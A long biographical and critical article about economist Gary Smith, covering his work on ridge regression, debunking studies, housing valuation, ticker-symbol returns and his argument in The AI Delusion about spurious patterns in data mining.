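# Gary Smith: an economist's path from statistics and finance to criticism of AI

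## Education, university posts and textbooks

Gary Nance Smith (born 11 November 1945) is an American economist and an emeritus professor at Pomona College, a liberal arts college in Claremont, California. His main fields are statistics and finance. Readers interested in AI usually know Smith for arguing, in books and many articles since *The AI Delusion* (2018), that computers find statistical patterns but cannot judge which of them mean anything. Salon's author page, *Gary N. Smith*, lists four books on AI and the misuse of data from 2018 to 2023, two of them written with the data scientist Jay Cordes. Smith was 72 when *The AI Delusion* came out and had started teaching at university 47 years earlier.

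In *Math-Frolic Interview #44*, published on a mathematics blog in 2018, Smith traced his interests to Martin Gardner's puzzle books, which he read as a schoolboy along with Gardner's *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*. He majored in mathematics at Harvey Mudd College, also in Claremont, and joined the debate team. The national debate topic in his first year, whether the federal government should set up public works for the unemployed, drew him towards economics.

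He went on to earn his PhD at Yale in 1971. James Tobin, a macroeconomist who later won the Nobel Prize in part for his analysis of financial markets, chaired his thesis committee. Yale then hired Smith as an assistant professor, at first to teach statistics and macroeconomics. The economics department surveyed students about which courses to add, and as Smith told it, "the runaway winners were Marx and the stock market". He had no interest in Marx, so he volunteered to create the stock market course, and found that he loved its mixture of mathematical theory, data and practical use. His move into finance was probably less accidental than this story suggests, since Tobin was a leading theorist of how people divide their wealth among assets and Smith's own papers of the mid-1970s were on the same subject.

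He left Yale in 1978 for the University of Houston, where he was an associate professor until 1981 and also held a visiting post at Rice University. Short biographies tend to leave out these three years. For example, Claremont McKenna College's notice for a talk on *The AI Delusion* mentions only his seven years at Yale and his chair at Pomona.

Smith's Fletcher Jones professorship of economics at Pomona College dates from 1981, according to the college's page *Gary N. Smith*. Pomona gave him its Wig award for excellence in teaching in 1992 and 1998. The page now lists him as emeritus but gives no retirement date, and further down it still lists the chair as running to the "present". The advance copy of a 2025 book also used the old title, according to the catalogue of USI Library. Author biographies can easily be out of date, so this is only weak evidence that he retired recently.

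### Prior knowledge in a financial model

Smith's early research grew out of a problem that Tobin and another Yale economist, William Brainard, set out in 1968 in "Pitfalls in Financial Model-Building". A bank or a household spreads its wealth over several assets, such as cash, bonds and mortgages, and how much it wants of each depends on the interest rates on all of them. Because wealth at any moment is fixed, a dollar drawn into bonds by a higher bond rate must come out of another asset, so the responses to any one rate must add up to zero across the assets. If a modeller writes each equation separately and leaves out the rates that look unimportant, the model can easily imply absurd behaviour in the asset that has no equation of its own.

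The solution is to include every rate in every equation, but the responses are then hard to estimate. Seven assets and seven rates make 49 responses, and the adding-up rule supplies only seven of them. Interest rates also rise and fall together. When two rates have always moved together, it is hard to tell from past data which one changed people's behaviour, a problem statisticians call multicollinearity. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line or an equation to data, still produces estimates, but individual estimates can change greatly when a few observations change, and some may have economically implausible signs.

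Smith and Brainard (1976), in *The Value of A Priori Information in Estimating a Financial Model*, asked whether economists can make better estimates by using a priori information, meaning beliefs they hold before looking at the data. One such belief is that a higher mortgage rate makes lenders want more mortgages.

One established way of adding such beliefs is mixed estimation, on which Smith published a short paper in 1978. The researcher writes each belief down as if it were an extra observation, gives it a weight according to how firmly he or she holds it, and fits the equation to the real and the invented observations together. In the simplest case, with equal confidence in every belief, the estimate is

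b = (X′X + kI)⁻¹(X′y + kb₀)

Here y is the column of outcomes, X is the table of explanatory variables, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and b₀ is the list of prior guesses, one for each coefficient. The number k is the variance of the noise in the data divided by the variance the researcher assigns to the guesses, so k is larger when the researcher is more confident in them. The estimate stays close to least squares when there is enough information in the data to make X′X much larger than k, and moves towards b₀ as that information decreases.

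Smith continued to work on this approach. EconPapers' *Details about Gary Smith* lists "Further Evidence on the Value of A Priori Information" in 1980 and a 1981 paper on specifying a full set of prior beliefs for asset demand equations, including how errors in one belief are related to errors in another. He also worked with Tobin, Brainard and David Backus on a model of the American economy with a detailed financial side, published in 1980. The paper on this model is the most cited of his Yale working papers on that list, with 53 citations. A less noticed paper from 1974 is "Further Notes on the Misuse of R²", where R² is the usual measure of how closely an equation fits its data.

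### The dispute over ridge regression

Many statisticians in the 1970s used ridge regression to treat multicollinearity, and Smith thought they were wrong. Campbell and Smith (1975) made the case against it in a 25-page Yale discussion paper, *A Critical Analysis of Ridge Regression*. The American Statistical Association invited a version for its 1979 meetings, and its journal printed "A Critique of Some Ridge Regression Methods" in March 1980. The article takes up eight pages, and the comments and reply take up another 22.

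Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard had introduced ridge regression to statistics in 1970. Their estimator is

b(k) = (X′X + kI)⁻¹X′y

which is the formula above with every prior guess set to zero. With k = 0 it is ordinary least squares. Raising k pulls the coefficients, taken together, towards zero, and it pulls hardest in the directions where the data vary least. It also guarantees an answer: multicollinearity makes X′X nearly impossible to invert, and adding k to each diagonal entry removes the problem. The price is bias, because the estimates are now off target on average. In exchange they vary less from sample to sample. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive k always gives a smaller mean squared error than least squares, though the proof does not tell a user which k that is, because the answer depends on the true coefficients.

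Smith and Campbell's central objection to ridge regression was that its estimates change when a model is rewritten in an equivalent form. For example, suppose a researcher predicts household spending from income, both measured in thousands of dollars as differences from their averages. The sum of squared incomes is 100, and the sum of income times spending is 80. Least squares gives 80/100, or 80 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of income. Ridge regression with k = 100 gives 80/200, or 40 cents. If the same incomes are recorded in tens of thousands of dollars, the two sums become 1 and 8. Least squares still gives 80 cents per dollar, but ridge regression with the same k gives 8/101, or about $79 of spending per $10,000 of income, which is less than one cent per dollar.

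Ridge regression estimates also depend on how the model is written, which is a harder problem than the choice of units. For example, a model may relate mortgage lending to a short-term and a long-term interest rate, with coefficients b₁ and b₂. The same model can be written using the short rate and the long rate minus the short rate, with coefficients b₁ + b₂ and b₂. Least squares makes identical predictions from either version. Ridge regression shrinks b₁ and b₂ in the first version but b₁ + b₂ and b₂ in the second, so the two versions imply different beliefs about the world, and the user adopts one of them without choosing it.

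Smith and Campbell also concluded that correlated variables do not show that the data are weak, since one can always recombine them into uncorrelated variables, some of which vary little. They considered shrinking all estimates towards zero a loose way of stating prior beliefs, sometimes based on what they called "ad hoc pseudoinformation". For example, an economist who expects people to spend most of an extra dollar has no reason to shrink that estimate towards zero.

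Donald Marquardt, a DuPont engineer who had helped to develop these methods, opened his published comment, "You should standardize the predictor variables in your regression models", by quoting such statements back at them. Standardizing a variable means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes its units. Sardy's *On the practice of rescaling covariates* gives Marquardt's two reasons for doing this. Coefficients on unitless variables can be compared with each other, and a method that shrinks all coefficients by the same rule makes sense only if they are on the same scale.

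The other discussants raised the choice of k. According to *The Raise Regression* (Salmerón Gómez, García García and García Pérez, 2021), Ronald Thisted complained that Smith and Campbell had ignored methods that choose k from the data, one of the most promising parts of the subject. Van Nostrand pointed out that the theory that gave ridge regression the same significance tests as least squares assumed a k fixed in advance, whereas in practice k usually depends on the data. Van Nostrand nevertheless thought the available studies suggested that the tests held approximately. Salmerón Gómez and colleagues still considered the matter unsettled forty years later.

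Marquardt's answer deals with the income example completely, because after standardization it makes no difference whether income is in dollars or in tens of thousands. But it does not deal with the interest rates, because a standardized gap between two rates is still a different variable from a standardized long rate, and shrinking its coefficient is still a different assumption. Standardizing also ties the amount of shrinkage to how much each variable happened to vary in the sample. Jensen and Ramirez (2010), in *Anomalies in Ridge Regression*, call this variation typically irrelevant and credit Smith and Campbell, among others, with raising the problem.

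The two sides agreed more than their exchange suggests. Looking back in December 1982, Marquardt wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that "all good data modeling must involve the explicit imposition of prior information", a statement Smith could have agreed with. They disagreed about whether "probably not very large" counts as information. Marquardt argued on practical grounds that biased estimators have a better record than least squares on badly conditioned data, even if for any given data set there are possible true values for which they do no better.

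Ridge regression became widely used despite Smith and Campbell's criticism. A 2020 article in *Technometrics*, *Ridge Regularization*, calls it "an essential concept" in its title. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the lack of invariance an "obvious problem", then recommends standardization as the convention. So Smith and Campbell were right about the mathematics, but most users accepted the problem. That is reasonable for someone who wants forecasts and can check them against new data. It is less reasonable for an economist who wants to know how a change in one interest rate affects lending, because the answer will depend partly on how the model was written down.

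This insistence that knowledge of the subject should come before the arithmetic resembles Smith's later criticism of AI, but the connection is an inference. In the 2018 interview, Smith traced *The AI Delusion* to more recent work. While collecting examples of statistical errors for *Standard Deviations* (2014), he noticed that many of the newer ones came from data mining, by which he means searching data for statistical patterns without a theory of which patterns to expect.

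### Textbooks

For most of his career, Smith wrote books mainly for students. The title page of his first textbook, *Money and Banking*, is dated 1981, although his own CV gives 1982. His later textbooks stayed close to the subjects he taught at Pomona, which InformIT's *Gary N. Smith* lists as macroeconomics, mathematical economics, money and banking, securities valuation and statistics. The publisher's biography for his 2017 investment guide, *Money Machine*, credits him with nine textbooks and seven educational software programs; by then he had written only a handful of books for general readers. The total number of his books varies with the date of the biography. Pomona's page, where the newest title is from 2020, gives 15, and RealClearEducation's *Gary Smith*, which accompanies a March 2024 article, gives 16.

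*Essential Statistics, Regression, and Econometrics* (second edition, 2015) starts with basic statistics and moves on to the methods economists use to estimate relationships. *Some Pretty Good Statistics Questions* followed in 2025. Smith held a National Science Foundation grant for an economics computer laboratory in the mid-1990s, and he described his approach to teaching in the title of a 1998 article, "Learning Statistics by Doing Statistics". He told Math-Frolic that most citizens would find basic statistics more useful than further mathematics. In his view, the essentials are telling good data from bad, knowing the limits of statistical inference and understanding the dangers of data mining.

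Smith's early statistics textbooks included a faulty example, a study claiming that famous people can postpone their deaths until after their birthdays. Several of his students tried to reproduce the result and could not, and Smith began checking other people's published findings.

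## Research on markets, luck and doubtful findings

The sociologist David Phillips had made the birthday claim in 1972, after comparing famous people's birth and death months. Deaths seemed to dip before the birth month and rise from then on, as if people could postpone death to celebrate their birthdays. When Smith's students could not reproduce this, Smith and another student, Heather Royer, rechecked the dates. In "Can the Famous Really Postpone Death?" (1998), they reported that Phillips had counted every death in the birth month as a death after the birthday. For example, a person born on 20 June who died on 3 June, 17 days before the birthday, counted as having postponed death. Of the 26 people who died in their birth month, 13 died before the birthday, 1 on it and 12 after it. Royer and Smith also sorted the deaths into 30-day periods before and after the birthday, and again found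 no sign of postponement.

The recount removed the support for the original claim, but 26 deaths are too few to rule out a small effect. If birthdays made no difference, between 8 and 17 of the 25 deaths that did not fall on a birthday would come after it about 96% of the time. Phillips also had much better evidence by then. *The Birthday*, a 1992 study of more than 2.7 million people by Phillips, Van Voorhees and Ruth, found that women were more likely to die in the week after their birthdays than in any other week, with a dip in deaths just before.

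Later results conflict. Discover's *One Thing You Can't Put Off* describes a study of 309,221 cancer deaths in Ohio, in which the biostatistician Donn Young found no evidence that people can control when they die. Mental Floss' *Are You Really More Likely to Die on Your Birthday?* describes a 2012 study that found the risk of death was almost 14% higher on birthdays. Some people may hold on until their birthday, but celebrations and stress could also explain the increase.

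Smith used new data to give a better test of another of Phillips's claims, that elderly Chinese women in California put off dying until after the Harvest Moon Festival. Phillips's 1990 study used deaths from 1960 to 1984. Smith looked at California deaths from 1985 to 2000 and, according to Science News' *Death Waits for No One*, found no such delay among elderly Asian immigrants. A real effect should reappear in new data, but there is no reason to expect this of a pattern that researchers found by trying different groupings of old data. Phillips's supporters can point to other replications. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, published a sympathetic account that mentions higher death rates just after Yom Kippur than just before it in New York and Budapest.

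Smith later disputed claims that Asian Americans are prone to fatal heart attacks on the fourth of the month (the "Baskerville effect"), that people with initials such as PIG die younger than people with initials such as ACE, and that hurricanes with female names kill more people. He usually objected that the researchers had many ways to arrange their data and had reported one that gave the result they wanted.

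### Regression to the mean

Luck can mislead people even when they have handled the data honestly. Suppose a student scores 130 on a test with an average of 100. The student is probably better than average, but people with very high scores are also more likely to have had good luck than bad. A sensible estimate of the student's ability is

estimated ability = r × score + (1 − r) × average

where r is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in ability. If r is 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124. On a second test of the same kind, students who scored 130 on the first should average about 124, although their ability has not changed. This is regression to the mean, and it works in both directions, so students with very low scores should tend to do better the second time.

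The formula is a simple case of the mixed estimation that Smith had used in the 1970s. With one observation y and one prior guess b₀, the mixed estimate is (y + kb₀)/(1 + k). Here luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores and ability for the rest, so k is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the estimate is (130 + 0.25 × 100)/1.25, which is again 124. Smith was therefore objecting to ridge regression's use of zero as the prior guess, not to shrinkage itself. Unlike zero, the class average is a reasonable guess about a student when nothing else is known.

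In "Shrunken Earnings Predictions are Better Predictions" (2004), Manfred Keil, Smith and his wife, Margaret Hwang Smith, who also taught at Pomona, applied the idea to stock analysts. An analyst's forecast of a company's earnings is an imperfect measure of its prospects, so unusually high or low forecasts are likely to be too extreme, and moving them toward the average makes them more accurate. If an analyst predicts growth of 30% for one company when the average forecast is 10%, and half the variation in forecasts reflects real differences between companies, the better prediction is 20%. Smith and Reid Dorsey-Palmateer published a similar result for interest rate forecasts in 2007.

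Investors who forget about regression to the mean tend to pay too much for companies that have just done well. In "The Real Dogs of the Dow" (2008), Smith and two co-authors found that companies dropped from the Dow Jones Industrial Average, usually after a bad spell, later did better than the companies that replaced them. Smith later wrote a book on regression for general readers, *What the Luck?* (2016).

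Smith also found evidence that some streaks are more than luck. A well-known 1985 study of basketball had found no evidence that players get "hot hands". Smith thought basketball was a poor test, because a player who has just scored may take more difficult shots and be guarded more closely. In bowling and horseshoe pitching, which do not have these problems, he found that players did somewhat better after doing well than after doing badly.

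### What a house is worth

If a run of good results is partly luck, a rising price is a poor reason to buy. Value investing, which Smith has recommended throughout his career, means judging an asset by the cash it will generate. Smith (2014), in *Why Are Some Home Values Resistant and Others Resilient?*, compares a stock to a money machine whose value is

V = X₁/(1 + R) + X₂/(1 + R)² + …

where X₁ is next year's cash, X₂ the cash in the year after, and R the return the buyer requires. If the cash grows at a steady rate g, lower than R, the sum simplifies to X₁/(R − g).

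The same method works for a house, because an owner does not have to pay rent. Suppose a house bought without a mortgage saves its owner $12,000 next year after taxes, insurance and maintenance, and that this saving grows by 2% a year. At a required return of 6%, the house is worth 12,000/(0.06 − 0.02) = $300,000. It would be worth $400,000 if the saving grew by 3% a year, and only $240,000 if it grew by 1%.

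On this view, a bubble occurs when people pay far more than the cash an asset generates could justify because they expect to sell it for even more. Smith's favourite kind of example is the Beanie Baby, a stuffed toy that pays its owner nothing. The one honouring Princess Diana sold for $500 in 2000 and for less than $10 by 2008.

### The 2006 housing paper

American house prices rose by about half between 2000 and 2005, and many economists suspected a bubble. They mostly compared prices with incomes or past prices. Margaret Hwang Smith and Gary Smith argued in *Bubble, Bubble, Where's the Housing Bubble?* (2006) that such comparisons cannot show whether a house is worth its price. They presented the paper at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in March that year. They had collected rents and sale prices for closely matched single-family homes in ten metropolitan areas and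 calculated the return a buyer would earn from the rent saved. They found no evidence of a bubble in most of the areas, and thought buying there still looked attractive as a long-term investment.

In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, a 2010 review of what economists had written before the crash, Gerardi, Foote and Willen considered this paper perhaps the "most adamant" of those that doubted a bubble. In it, only San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, appeared significantly overpriced, while Boston, Chicago and San Bernardino County, east of Los Angeles, appeared significantly underpriced.

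Brookings chose two discussants with very different views of the market. Robert Shiller of Yale had warned in June 2005 of a bubble that "probably will end ugly", a warning Smith and Smith noted in their opening. He had also suggested that inflation-adjusted prices might fall by half over a decade. Christopher Mayer had co-written a 2005 paper that found little evidence of a bubble and attributed high prices partly to low interest rates.

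The main objection to the Smiths' method was that it assumed house prices would keep rising. Mother Jones' *The House Price Bubble* (2006), an article from the Century Foundation, pointed out that their baseline had prices rising 3% a year, which "assumes away the bubble", and criticized them for ignoring risk. A buyer who puts 10% down on a $500,000 house loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10%, and after a 20% fall owes $50,000 more than the house is worth. Econlib (2006), an economics blog, was more sympathetic. It argued that prices were high by historical standards but reasonable relative to rents, and put the chance of a bubble at about 20%. But it noted that people had used a similar argument to justify very high stock prices in 1999.

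The growth assumption matters more when a house is expensive relative to its rent. The $300,000 house above returns 4% a year in saved rent, so it needs growth to reach 6%. If the same house cost $150,000, it would return 8% without any growth. The Smiths made this case for Indianapolis, where the objection matters little. It is much more serious in expensive parts of California, where more of the return had to come from growth.

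National prices then fell almost 32% from peak to trough on the S&P/Case-Shiller index. Smith's 2014 follow-up used a Federal Housing Finance Agency index, which showed a fall of only 7.5% between 2005 and 2010. That index leaves out many of the riskiest loans, and 2005 was before the peak, so the figure makes the crash look milder than it was. Among the ten areas, prices rose 7% in Dallas and 9% in New Orleans but fell 36% in San Bernardino, which the Smiths had thought underpriced.

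Smith's follow-up found that areas with high prices relative to rents in 2005 tended to suffer the largest falls. The two exceptions were San Mateo, the one area that the 2006 paper had singled out as overpriced, and San Bernardino, one of those it had considered a bargain.

He then looked at 116 California communities where home values had risen an average of 134% in five years, then fallen an average of 23% in the next five. After allowing for the size of the earlier boom and 11 social and economic factors, a price/rent ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall about 2.8 percentage points larger. This effect was small compared with the 16-point standard deviation of the price changes, so price/rent ratios helped only a little in predicting which communities would be hit hardest.

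Gerardi and colleagues argue that economists had no reliable way to tell in 2005 what houses should cost, and that optimistic forecasts were not unreasonable, even though they turned out wrong. This is a fair defence of the 2006 paper, which made claims about ten areas and did not include Las Vegas, Phoenix or Miami. It is a weaker defence of Smith and Smith's *Houseonomics* (2008), a book for home buyers that appeared in March 2008, when prices were already falling. In it, they wrote that homes were "still attractively priced in most of the United States".

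The Smiths were writing for people who would stay in their homes for many years, and national prices did eventually recover. But a family that had to sell in San Bernardino in 2010 could not wait for that. The Smiths' method was much better suited to estimating a patient owner's return than the danger of a crash. The housing economists Glaeser and Nathanson later wrote that the episode had "all the classic attributes of a real estate bubble", so Smith was largely wrong on the question in the title of the Smiths' paper. He was quicker to see a bubble in China. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists a 2019 working paper by Smith and Wesley Liang, "The Chinese Real Estate Bubble", which came out more than two years before the developer Evergrande defaulted.

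### Stocks with clever ticker symbols

Smith also looked for cases in which stock prices don't reflect value, and some of his findings are as odd as the ones he debunked. He reported that American stocks do better on days when New York is sunny, and that stocks with witty ticker symbols, such as Southwest Airlines' LUV, beat the market. These findings may themselves be the result of data mining.

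The ticker study began in 2006 with two Pomona students. In Mind Matters' *A BABY, a GEEK, and a COW* (2019), Smith recalled, "I hadn't expected to find much." But a portfolio of 82 stocks with tickers like these returned 24% a year from 1984 to 2005, against 12% for the market. Sixty-five percent of the stocks beat the market, and they came from 31 industries, so the result did not depend on a few big winners.

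Smith had a theory, so by his own definition the study was not data mining. He told ThinkAdvisor, in *5 Investment Ideas to Keep, 5 to Trash* (2020), that people thinking of investing in the pet industry are more likely to remember a company called WOOF. Adam Alter and Danny Oppenheimer, at Princeton University, similarly found that newly listed stocks with pronounceable symbols did better in their first days of trading.

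The theory does not explain the result very well. If a memorable symbol makes investors pay more for a stock, the price should rise when they notice it, and later buyers should earn less because they are paying more for the same cash flows. To beat the market for decades, the stocks would have to keep growing more popular, or the companies would have to be better businesses for some other reason. Hindsight is also a problem, because people who choose clever symbols after the fact may favour companies they have heard of, which tend to be the ones that succeeded. The investing blog Daily Speculations raised this concern and tried its own list of 20 novel symbols. Those stocks gained 157% on average, against 132% for the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

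In *The Name Game*, Baer, Barry and Smith (2019) retested the idea in two ways. In one, they followed the 22 stocks still in the original portfolio at the end of 2005 for the next 13 years. This is a proper test because the list was already fixed. The stocks returned 13.2% a year, and 19 of the 22 beat the market. But daily returns vary so much that a difference this large from the market's return would arise by chance about 11% of the time (p = 0.107), so the result does not meet the usual 5% standard.

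The reported gap is also too big. Baer and colleagues put the market's growth at 4.9% a year, but the average and standard deviation of daily market returns they report imply about 7%. The clever stocks would still be about six points ahead.

For their second test, the researchers searched about 13,000 NASDAQ symbols, chose 69 and asked 237 people to pick the cleverest. The top 20 returned 11.3% a year, but this time the difference from the market was far from statistically significant (p = 0.347). The hindsight problem applies here too, because the survey took place after the returns were known. Papa John's Pizza (PZZA) got the most votes, and the researchers acknowledged that familiarity may have affected people's choices.

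They then combined the two lists and calculated that 32 winners out of 42 would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00094). This calculation treats every stock as an independent coin toss. But three companies, with the ticker symbols BOOM, LENS and CHIC, are on both lists, and both portfolios leaned towards small companies, whose shares tend to rise and fall together. The 22 original stocks remain the best evidence for the effect, and they are suggestive at most. Smith and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that the effect "strongly contradicts the efficient market hypothesis", the theory that investors cannot beat the market with public information.

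## From data mining to The AI Delusion

Smith at least had a theory for his ticker symbols, unlike the data miners he had come across while compiling *Standard Deviations*. In the *Math-Frolic Interview #44*, he singled out "The End of Theory", a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the technology magazine *Wired*. Anderson wrote that with enough data "correlation supersedes causation", so science can advance without models or explanations. Smith called this "a dangerous argument". He thought people who believe computers are smarter than humans will let them make important decisions, such as those on bail, sentencing and parole, using patterns that may be coincidences.

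Other scientists also thought Anderson had gone too far. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, wanted to tone down the boldest claims and combine large data sets with theory. But attitudes to data mining had changed, and Smith (2019) gives an example in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*. The economist Ronald Coase used to warn, "If you torture the data long enough, it will confess." In 2007 a computer scientist quoted this in the foreword to a book on data mining, called the confession a "lofty goal", and recommended better instruments of torture.

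### The argument of the book

The central argument of Smith's *The AI Delusion* (2018), which he supports with many examples, is that people should not let software that finds patterns in data decide who gets bail, a job or a loan, or which stocks to buy. His reason is that large data sets contain many patterns that arise by chance, and the software cannot distinguish these from patterns that reflect a cause.

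Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. Suppose a researcher has 100 series of numbers, such as prices, temperatures and counts of internet searches. They form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, of which 10 are truly related. The researcher uses the usual 5% test, which flags one unrelated pair in 20, so it will flag about 247 of the other 4,940 pairs. Even if the test catches all 10 real relationships, they make up only about 4% of the flagged pairs. With 1,000 series and still only 10 real relationships, there are 499,500 pairs and about 24,975 false finds, and the share of real ones falls to 0.04%.

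The more variables a computer searches, the less likely any given pattern it finds is to be meaningful. Smith calls this the paradox of big data, because more data ought to help. In Mind Matters (2026), he still held that the chance of a data-mined pattern being useful was "getting ever closer to zero".

The fall from 4% to 0.04% depends heavily on assuming that the extra 900 series bring no new real relationships. If real relationships were as common among the new pairs as among the old ones, there would be about 1,009 of them and their share would stay at 4%. Smith says that the number of useful relationships is limited. This is plausible for stock prices, because investors who discover a reliable pattern will trade on it until it disappears, but less plausible for a hospital that starts recording blood tests it used to ignore. The calculation also favors the data miner by assuming that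 tests detect every real relationship, when in practice they miss some.

Smith also relies on a mathematical proof by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2015) showed that any large enough database must contain regular patterns, even if it consists of random numbers. A simple result of the same kind is that any six people must include either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The proof is less useful in practice than it sounds, because a database may have to be enormous before it is certain to contain a particular kind of pattern, whereas the arithmetic of pairs applies to databases of ordinary size.

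Smith supported the second premise, that software cannot tell chance from cause, by arguing that computers do not know what words or numbers refer to. His evidence included image-recognition programs that mistook black and yellow lines for a school bus, and a test with sentences such as "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick." A person knows at once that "it" means the tree, and would mean the axe if the last word were "small". In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% of such sentences right, compared with 44% for guessing.

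This evidence soon became outdated. Ernest Davis, one of the people behind the competition, later acknowledged with four co-authors that language models were scoring above 90% on these sentences by 2019. A chatbot can now explain why temperatures in an Australian town should not move American stock prices. Smith's premise still holds for a trading program that receives only columns of numbers, but it is no longer safe to assume that it holds for all software.

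The philosopher Edward Feser took a stronger view than Smith's argument needed. In a favourable review in the September 2019 City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, Feser compared a computer to a slide rule, which does not understand its markings. He argued that better software could not solve the problem because the errors show that computers are not doing what people do when they see or read. He concluded that machines "will always remain infinitely dumber" than people. Even if he is right about understanding, the errors could still become less common, and a bank or a hospital will care mostly about the errors.

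### Testing patterns on new data

Machine-learning researchers also guard against chance patterns, usually by fitting a model to one part of the data and testing how well it predicts the rest. Smith had checked the Harvest Moon claim in much the same way, using deaths from later years.

In his paper on trading algorithms, Smith demonstrates why he thinks this is not enough. He had a computer search 100 variables for pairs that predicted the next day's level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. (He counts 9,900 models, though 100 variables make only 4,950 distinct pairs.) For 2016, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual index. Smith asked readers to imagine that its two variables were the daily high in Curtin, Australia, and the daily low in Antelope, Montana. Then he revealed that all 100 variables were random numbers. In 2017, the same model's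 predictions had a correlation of −0.54 with the index, so they tended to be higher when the index was lower.

He then checked all the other models against the 2017 data. Their average correlation was 0.73 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2017, as one would expect of random numbers. But 129 models had correlations above 0.90 in 2016, and six of these had even higher ones in 2017. A computer that kept searching would find those six, and they would seem to have passed the test. Smith concluded that "set-aside data are not a cure for energetic data-miners".

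This is true, but the best model from 2016, which a trader would naturally have picked, failed the test, and held-out data are meant to catch such failures. The six lucky models are a danger to a trader who keeps testing models on the same 2017 data until one passes. A second test on new data can help a lot. If the researcher retests the 257 finds from the earlier calculation, only about 12 of the 247 false ones should pass, so if all 10 real relationships pass again, their share rises from 4% to about 45%. With 1,000 series, about 1,249 false finds would remain after the second test, and it would take two more rounds of new data to reduce them to about three. That is feasible for a website that can run a new experiment every afternoon, but an investor who needs a year of prices for each round would have to wait years.

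The 0.93 is also less impressive than it looks because Smith's random variables must have drifted up and down, as stock prices do. If each variable had been a fresh random draw on each of the year's roughly 250 trading days, a typical pair would have had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the index, but Smith's average was 0.73. The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold described in 1974 how series that drift often appear to be related, even when nobody has searched for a relationship. Predicting daily changes in the index instead of its level would have removed most of the effect.

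Another defence is to require stronger evidence when there have been more tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 250 observations in each series, a correlation of about 0.12 passes an ordinary 5% test. If a researcher tests every pair of series, the correction raises the required correlation to about 0.28 for 100 series and about 0.33 for 1,000. This small increase lets the researcher search a hundred times as many pairs and still have only a 5% chance of finding even one false relationship. However, the researcher will probably miss real relationships that are weaker than the required correlation.

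SuperDataScience's *SDS 391*, a podcast episode with the data miner John Elder, describes a more flexible method called target shuffling. The researcher scrambles the outcomes so they no longer match the other data, repeats the whole search many times, and counts how often the scrambled data produce a pattern as good as the original. Both methods need an honest count of what the researcher tried, because no formula can correct for the unreported attempts that Smith often suspected in his debunking studies.

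Researchers also use regularization, a family of methods that includes the ridge regression Smith criticized in the 1970s. These methods shrink a model's coefficients, which makes chance patterns less harmful, but researchers cannot use them to tell that a strong correlation with the weather in Montana is a coincidence.

AI's results in finance have mostly been closer to Smith's expectations than to the advertising. Scientific American's *Don’t Trust AI for Important Things Such As Investment Decisions* reports that AIEQ, a fund in which AI makes the investment decisions without human intervention, had returned 63% in total by the end of 2023, against 108% for the S&P 500. A similar fund, MIND, had lost 12% by the time it shut in 2022, while the index gained 65%. These are weak grounds for preferring human judgement, though, since most funds run by people also trail the index over long periods.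 In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes a more telling recent study of trading programs based on large language models. The programs made spectacular returns on old data, but even the best lost half their performance or more when the researchers tested them on dates after the models' training had ended, probably because the models could no longer rely on memorized outcomes.

### Decisions about people

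Smith's favourite hiring example is a program for finding good programmers. As he recounts in Mind Matters' *AI Is Still a Delusion*, it favoured people who often visited a particular Japanese manga site, because several good programmers in its database did so. The company's chief scientist admitted that visiting the site did not make people good programmers but thought the correlation was useful anyway. She said that the program kept changing the variables it used as correlations came and went. She saw this as flexibility, but Smith took it as a sign that the correlations had been coincidences all along.

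The chief scientist had a point, because a correlation can be useful without being causal. An interest in programming might lead people both to write good code and to visit the site. But such a correlation can easily disappear. If applicants learn that visiting the site helps them get jobs, they will all start visiting it, and visits will no longer indicate ability. Smith (2024) lists other programs with the same weakness, including one that assessed loan applicants by how they used their phones and another that set car insurance rates by the words people used on Facebook.

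Bail is a harder case for Smith. He objected that courts cannot evaluate the patterns inside a black box, a program whose workings are hidden from its users. But researchers can test a program without knowing how it works, by comparing its predictions with what later happens. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did this with New York City arrest records in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that following an algorithm's ranking of risk could cut pre-trial offences, mainly missed court appearances, by up to about 25% without jailing more people. The figure is uncertain because nobody knows how the defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved outside. The algorithm used charges and past records, which a judge would also consider relevant, so the result fits Smith's preference for starting with sensible variables. But it counts against letting people make the final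 decision just because they understand what the variables mean.

### The books with Jay Cordes

Smith wrote his next two books on data with Jay Cordes, a data scientist who graduated from Pomona in mathematics in 1993. According to Claremont McKenna College, where Cordes gave a talk, he wanted to steer future data scientists away from pitfalls he had seen in the corporate world. *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (Smith and Cordes, 2019) has a chapter on each pitfall. Some appear in Smith's earlier work, such as putting data before theory and being surprised by regression to the mean. Others have more to do with the workplace, such as using bad data, "worshiping math" and "worshiping computers". The last chapter is a case study of the Great Recession, which followed the housing crash that Smith had not expected. The book won a 2020 PROSE award from the Association of American Publishers.

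*The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020) also explains why people fall for coincidences. Early humans who noticed patterns, such as the seasons or the sounds of predators, were more likely to survive, and Smith and Cordes think we have inherited a habit of assuming that patterns mean something. The philosopher Frank Cabrera reviewed the book for the journal *Metascience*, and McCarty (2021), in *phantoms of Big Data*, posted extracts to an academic mailing list. Cabrera found the book engaging and suitable for a wide audience, and highlighted its example of murders and iPod sales, which both rose between 2004 and 2006. Cabrera concluded that "even experts can be bewitched by misleading patterns".

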